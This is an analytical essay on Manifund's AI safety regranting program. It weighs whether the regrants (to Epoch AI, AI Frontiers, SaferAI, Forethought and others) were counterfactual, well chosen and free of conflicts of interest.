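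Politics explains more in Elmore's case. She says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy refused to consider supporting a pause, for reasons that made no sense to her. Private foundations also have a stronger legal reason to be careful than Manifund does, because they can owe a tax on grants earmarked for lobbying. But regrantors did little to fill the gap. Elmore raised 6 percent of what she asked for, and the large gifts came from Colbourn, who didn't need a regrantor to find her. At least one of the larger funders, SFF, was also willing to give her group something through its speculation grants.

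There is little evidence from the 2025 cycle that regrantors specialize in politically awkward causes. Among the cycle's AI safety grants, only "The Deal of the Century: Targeted Persuasion Campaign for a US-China AI Treaty" has a title that clearly describes a campaign for a particular policy. It received $10,000 from Kidd, about half a percent of the cycle's money. Titles can be misleading, and some of the other groups may campaign too. But a film, a set of interactive explainers and a blogging fellowship received $267,000 in total, and few funders would find any of those politically embarrassing.

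Some grants helped groups that struggled to raise money elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, including Lightcone and SaferAI, a French policy group that can't take Coefficient Giving's money. Support for controversial campaigns seems to depend mostly on the individual regrantor. Becker looked for such projects in 2023, but by 2025 he was spending most of his budget on cyberattack research and AI Digest, and nobody else had started looking for them on any scale.

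## How Manifund and its regrantors judge their own grants

Manifund has published two reviews of its regrants and used both to ask donors for money. Richardson's 2025 review covers three grants he admired and three he thought suited the program less well. The 2026 review covers only successes. Becker's account of his own first budget deals more directly with what would have happened without him.

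### The 2026 list of best grants

The recipients on the 2026 list are Timaeus, Apollo, the WMDP benchmark, ChinaTalk, Bloom and Neuronpedia, and Long. Together they received about $740,000, a seventh of the $5.2 million that Manifund reports as its regranting budget to date. Manifund argues that giving is "hits-based" and that a few successes can therefore prove the value of the whole program.

That can be true, but if the other six sevenths of the money achieved nothing, the listed grants would have to be worth seven times what they cost for the program to break even. Apollo, one of the weaker cases, received 45 percent of the listed money. Without it, the remaining listed grants would have to be worth about 13 times their cost. Only value that the regrants caused should count toward these multiples.

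To draw up the list, someone at Manifund asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that carries out office tasks, to look through the regrants and rank the best ones in hindsight. Manifund used Claude's first five choices and its eighth. The post doesn't explain what instructions Claude had or why Manifund skipped the sixth and seventh.

A model ranking grants can easily find how much a grantee later raised, how many people it employs and what it published. It will find much less about who else was willing to fund the grantee at the time, and some of what it finds will be Manifund's and the grantees' own descriptions. A grant that led to a useful private briefing would probably rank low. Manifund thought Claude did "a pretty good job", so the ranking agreed with the staff's opinions, but those opinions probably rest on much the same evidence.

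### Richardson's three good and three less suitable grants

Richardson had recently joined Manifund from the Quebec AI institute Mila, and described his opinions as low-confidence "hot takes". He looked for early projects that needed money quickly, that Coefficient Giving might miss, and that a regrantor was unusually well placed to judge. He named Timaeus, ChinaTalk and Leech's survey of AI safety research as good examples, and Epoch AI, AI Frontiers and SaferAI as less suitable ones.

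In comments on the review, Chen insisted that he didn't consider these three grants bad. He compared the best regrants to angel investments, in which someone backs founders whom others undervalue. He thought the three less suitable grants were more like extra money for a company that professional investors had already funded. The recipients might use the money well, but other funders would learn nothing new from the grants.

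This criticism is serious because it covers nearly half the money regranted in 2024 and the first months of 2025. Regrantors gave only about $1.2 million in that period, and $550,000 of it went to the three grants that Manifund's own reviewer considered a poor fit for the program, all made around the start of 2025. The three good examples received $189,200.

### The shallow review of AI safety

Leech's "shallow review" is the cheapest of the six grants and the easiest to check. In Manifund's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, he offered three versions. For $8,000, his team would spend 80 hours skimming new work and updating the previous edition. For $13,000, they would check more details and add more analysis. For $17,000, they would also cover academic research and produce a "glossy formal report" for policy people.

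Leech raised $26,000 from all sources, $9,000 more than the fullest version was supposed to cost, but the policy report never appeared. Richardson notes that Coefficient Giving decided not to fund it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the $21,000 from Manifund would have covered it. Some of that money may have arrived too late to change the plan, though.

The 2024 edition received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the one before. Richardson found that a little disappointing but would have made the grant anyway. Nanda was less sure that it had been a particularly good grant. Richardson doesn't say why, but Nanda's opinion deserves some weight because he provided $8,000 of the $9,000 in regrants.

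Funders have kept paying for new editions, which is probably better evidence of the survey's value than votes are. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organizes about 800 links. Its authors spent around two hours on each entry and also track research directions that didn't work out. Arb, Leech's company, credits Coefficient Giving as the funder and doesn't mention the money left over from 2024.

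Leech has since become a regrantor and offered to fund another edition in full. In a comment on Manifund, he disclosed that he had run the earlier editions and promised that neither he nor Arb would take any of the money. He also answered the objection, rare in 2024, that anyone can have an AI model write such a survey. His team had tried this the year before and found that the model divided up the field very poorly.

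### Epoch AI's confidential benchmark

In January 2025 Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, to pilot a new benchmark. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. The proposal, Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, is a few sentences long because Epoch didn't want anyone to copy the idea. Aschenbrenner argued that credible tests of important abilities, such as automating AI research, would help policymakers see what was coming. He also thought Epoch's work on AI trends was outstanding.

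Richardson had several objections:

- **Secrecy:** Other funders couldn't learn anything about the project from the regrant, so they had no reason to add to it.
- **Size:** He would have preferred smaller grants to more projects, or a large grant that several regrantors supported.
- **Other funding:** Epoch had plenty of money, but none for this benchmark. He wondered whether Epoch's leaders and usual funders thought it less valuable than their other work.
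- **Speeding up AI:** Developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers, and a good benchmark can supply questions for that. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had sole access to most of it.

Chen thought the secrecy was reasonable when he approved the grant, and he added that Manifund would gladly support Epoch without restrictions. Regrantors could also have given to Epoch's open appeal on Manifund, *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, to which Nanda gave $5,000.

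Epoch AI's *Funders* acknowledges that many of Epoch's projects may advance AI, and says Epoch is neutral on whether AI progress is good. Epoch takes on such projects when their main purpose is to improve public understanding. That may satisfy donors who share its neutrality, but many people give to an AI safety program because they are not neutral about AI progress.

The objection about other funding has held up well. Coefficient Giving had given Epoch $13.2 million before the regrant and has given it another $34.6 million since, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million. Epoch could probably have found $200,000 for a pilot it considered important.

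Aschenbrenner expected Epoch to release the pilot in spring 2025 and the full benchmark that summer. More than a year later, Epoch still listed the grant only as "Pilot for New Benchmark". It has worked on several benchmarks since, but the ones it has described have other backers. OpenAI commissioned the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot for a set of unsolved mathematics problems. METR helped develop MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks that Epoch's staff discuss in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

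One of these may have grown out of Aschenbrenner's pilot, but Epoch hasn't connected any of them to it, so for now the grant belongs in the "no public trace" class. Outsiders can't tell whether the pilot showed cheaply that the idea didn't work, which would have been a respectable result.

### AI Frontiers and its editor-in-chief

Hendrycks made the largest of the three grants, $250,000, to a publication that his own Center for AI Safety was starting. Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety* describes a website that would publish expert articles faster than an academic journal and with more care than social media. The money was for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing.

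Richardson liked the idea and was impressed by the first two weeks of articles. But he objected to funding it through the regranting program, because people who admire the center can give to it directly, and donors to the program are paying for Hendrycks's ability to find and compare other people's work.

Hendrycks disputed that his grant to AI Frontiers was among the less suitable ones. The project was only weeks old, and he suggested WMDP as a better example because it was similar and had had more time to show results. Manifund put WMDP on its list of best grants a year later. But Richardson's objection is about who chose the project, so it applies to WMDP too, however useful the benchmark has been. The two grants total $440,000, and Hendrycks was involved in both projects.

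In his one-sentence disclosure for AI Frontiers, he said he would be advising the project. The proposal listed him first on the team, and he became editor-in-chief, so "advising" understated his role.

The project has delivered what it promised. Hendrycks published an essay on the site in September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*, and AI Frontiers' *About* lists a team of seven and invites submissions from outside experts. It is much harder to find out who reads the site. The Center for AI Safety now funds it, which suggests the center might also have paid for the launch if Hendrycks had spent his regranting budget elsewhere.

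### SaferAI's growth

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, works on standards for managing AI risks and rates AI companies' safety practices. Gleave gave it $100,000 in February 2025, about a quarter of his whole Manifund budget. He wrote on Manifund that he would in principle have been excited to fund the next $300,000. He declared no conflict of interest and knew the founder, Siméon Campos, mainly from chatting at conferences about twice a year.

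Gleave himself had raised the main objection to the grant, which was that SaferAI was growing fast under inexperienced leaders who had to coordinate standards, company ratings and policy advice. Richardson reasoned that a grant does less for a group short of both money and management than for one short only of money. He was happier for the money to go to Campos, who had been living on other grants, than to more junior staff.

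In reply, Gleave called SaferAI one of very few policy groups with any traction in the European Union, and the only one he could think of in France. He also pointed out that SaferAI can't take Coefficient Giving's money. This is a strong answer because Coefficient Giving was the funder most likely to have paid instead. But SaferAI had several other funders, which it wouldn't name publicly.

The closing report on Manifund is one line long: "General support and hiring two ML researchers." SaferAI's later work is easier to follow elsewhere:

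- By August 2025 it had helped the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 write its framework for managing AI risks, according to Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*.
- In October 2025 the British government hired it for £63,543 to review the AI Security Institute's methods of assessing risk. Find Tender's *Justification* (2025) shows that the government awarded the contract without competition, for technical reasons.
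- That December, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argued that developers should trace each path from a hazard to actual harm and estimate its likelihood and severity.
- In February 2026 it joined a group advising the European Commission's AI Office on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

SaferAI has therefore grown and delivered. It is harder to tell whether its managers were overstretched. It had planned to concentrate on fewer things, but BlueDot Impact's *Inside SaferAI* describes four streams of work in 2026 and four open jobs. By then Henry Papadatos had replaced Campos as executive director, and Campos had moved to the board. The change could reflect the problem Richardson worried about, but founders step down for many other reasons.

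Gleave runs FAR.AI, the research group that leads the European project (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The partnership came a year after the regrant, so it doesn't make his disclosure wrong, but it gives him an interest in SaferAI's reputation now.

### Chen's four warning signs

Chen noticed that each of the three less suitable grants was for $100,000 or more, went to an established organization with plenty of money, and came from a single regrantor, who was extremely busy.

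He then gave reasons to doubt all four. A regrantor is sometimes right to spend everything on one bet. A group with a good record may use extra money better than a new one. Most regrants have only one regrantor behind them, and waiting for a second can lead each to hold back until the other commits. Busy people are usually busy because they are competent. Chen also admitted that famous regrantors make it easier for Manifund to raise money, though he didn't want to give that too much weight.

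Grants from the 2025 cycle support his point about single regrantors. Of the 88 projects on Manifund's dashboard, 63 had only one regrantor, so this warning sign would apply to most of the projects. Seven of the eight largest had at least two regrantors, but in some cases one of them gave nearly all the money, as Leech did for the film and Ngo did for Apart.

The table applies three of the signs to the grants Chen had in mind and to four others. It leaves out busyness because most of the well-known regrantors have demanding jobs.

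| Recipient | $100,000 or more | Already well funded | Single regrantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Frontiers | Yes | Yes, through its parent center | Yes |
| SaferAI | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| WMDP benchmark | Yes | No, two students | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Yes | Yes | No, three |
| Forethought | Yes | Yes | No, five |
| Lightcone | Only in total | Yes | No, four |

WMDP and Apollo each show two of the three signs, yet Manifund counts both among its best grants. So the signs are poor predictors of failure. They are more useful for spotting recipients that could have found the money elsewhere.

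All five of Forethought's regrantors gave in February 2026. Nanda asked the group to apply and gave $200,000, four times the top of Manifund's advertised range for regrants. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and wrote that Forethought's work had led him and some of his collaborators into several new areas of safety research. Because he had used the work, he knew more about its value than an ordinary donor would.

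But there was much less evidence that Forethought needed the money. Five endorsements make it more likely that Forethought is good, but also that another funder would have noticed it. The $365,000 was 18 percent of the cycle's money and would have paid for 58 grants of median size, if regrantors could have found that many good ones.

The case for Lightcone's $135,000 is stronger because no single grant was larger than $50,000 and Lightcone had trouble raising money from the usual funders. As with SaferAI, an established group may still have few other sources of funding. The tradeoff is clearest for Hobbhahn. His $25,000 was about half of his remaining budget, which he had meant for individuals studying scheming, and none of his other grants in the cycle was larger than $10,000.

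Two of Lightcone's four regrantors, Mangla and Larsen, also disclosed possible conflicts of interest. Mangla works at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI and was working with Lightcone on new projects. Larsen added a conflict-of-interest note to his comment. Together they gave $60,000 of the $135,000.

Such ties are hard to avoid in a program that relies on what experts know about their colleagues. Richardson praised Hubinger's grant to Timaeus partly because Hubinger had mentored its founder. Manifund asks regrantors on its form about professional, financial, family, romantic and housemate relationships, but regrantors interpret the question differently. Aschenbrenner declared no conflict with Epoch, although he planned to spend some time mentoring the pilot. Having mentored somebody mostly gives a regrantor better information. The conflict of interest is more serious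 when the regrantor's own organization receives the money, as happened with AI Frontiers.

### Becker's account of his first budget

Looking back on his eight grants, Becker still stood by most of them. He wrote that he had been the first donor to nearly all of them and that most had later raised significant sums from others. The main exception at the time was ChinaTalk, which has since raised much more.

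The claim of being first needs qualifying. Elmore and Sadler, for example, already had some money from others, and Becker does mention "minor caveats". He also grew more confident when other regrantors endorsed or deferred to his reasoning on four of the projects, but they knew little more than he did about how those projects would turn out.

His notes on why each project might otherwise have gone unfunded are more useful:

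| Becker's reason | Grantees | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Would not have asked for money without him | Long, Zhonghao He, Pan | $10,450 |
| Coefficient Giving had more or less passed | ALERT, Good Ancestors | $18,000 |
| Difficult for philanthropists to support | ChinaTalk, Elmore | $20,050 |
| None given | The Base Rate Times | $2,500 |

The three grants to people who hadn't asked for money are the most likely to have made a difference, because other funders can't approve an application that nobody has written. Two of them led to papers. But the three made up only a fifth of the money, and Long in particular might well have applied somewhere later. The largest funder's refusal to fund ALERT and Good Ancestors is decent evidence that they needed the grants, though other regrantors were also willing to support both.

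Becker suggested several reasons why his network had been less of an advantage than he expected. He thought people mostly hear about opportunities in person, and he had been unusually isolated in 2023. He also thought that part of a $50,000 budget was too little for anyone to suggest he help start an organization, and that the people he asked weren't in the habit of looking for new projects.

His later grants fit the first two explanations. By the 2025 cycle he had a larger budget and an office full of people in the field. His METR colleagues' enthusiasm led him to Peters, and also led him to put most of his money into one group.

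Becker had worried about this kind of limit. He expected the value of regrantors' grants to fall quickly as budgets grow, because each regrantor hears about only so many good projects. Manifund draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same idea, that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. If so, new money should go to new regrantors before it goes to larger budgets. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 does both, with $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for 20 others. The 2026 list probably makes the larger budgets look more promising than they are, since all of its grants date from the program's first 14 months.

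Becker liked some projects but left them to other funders, who paid for all of them, including one by the researcher Lawrence Chan. These projects are the closest thing to a comparison group for his own eight grantees. They show that he could tell which projects other funders would pay for, but not that his grantees would have found money elsewhere.

Many regrants to groups that every expert in the field already knows probably go to projects of that kind. Forethought is one of those groups, and its $365,000 may have done little more than let it expand sooner or save another funder money.
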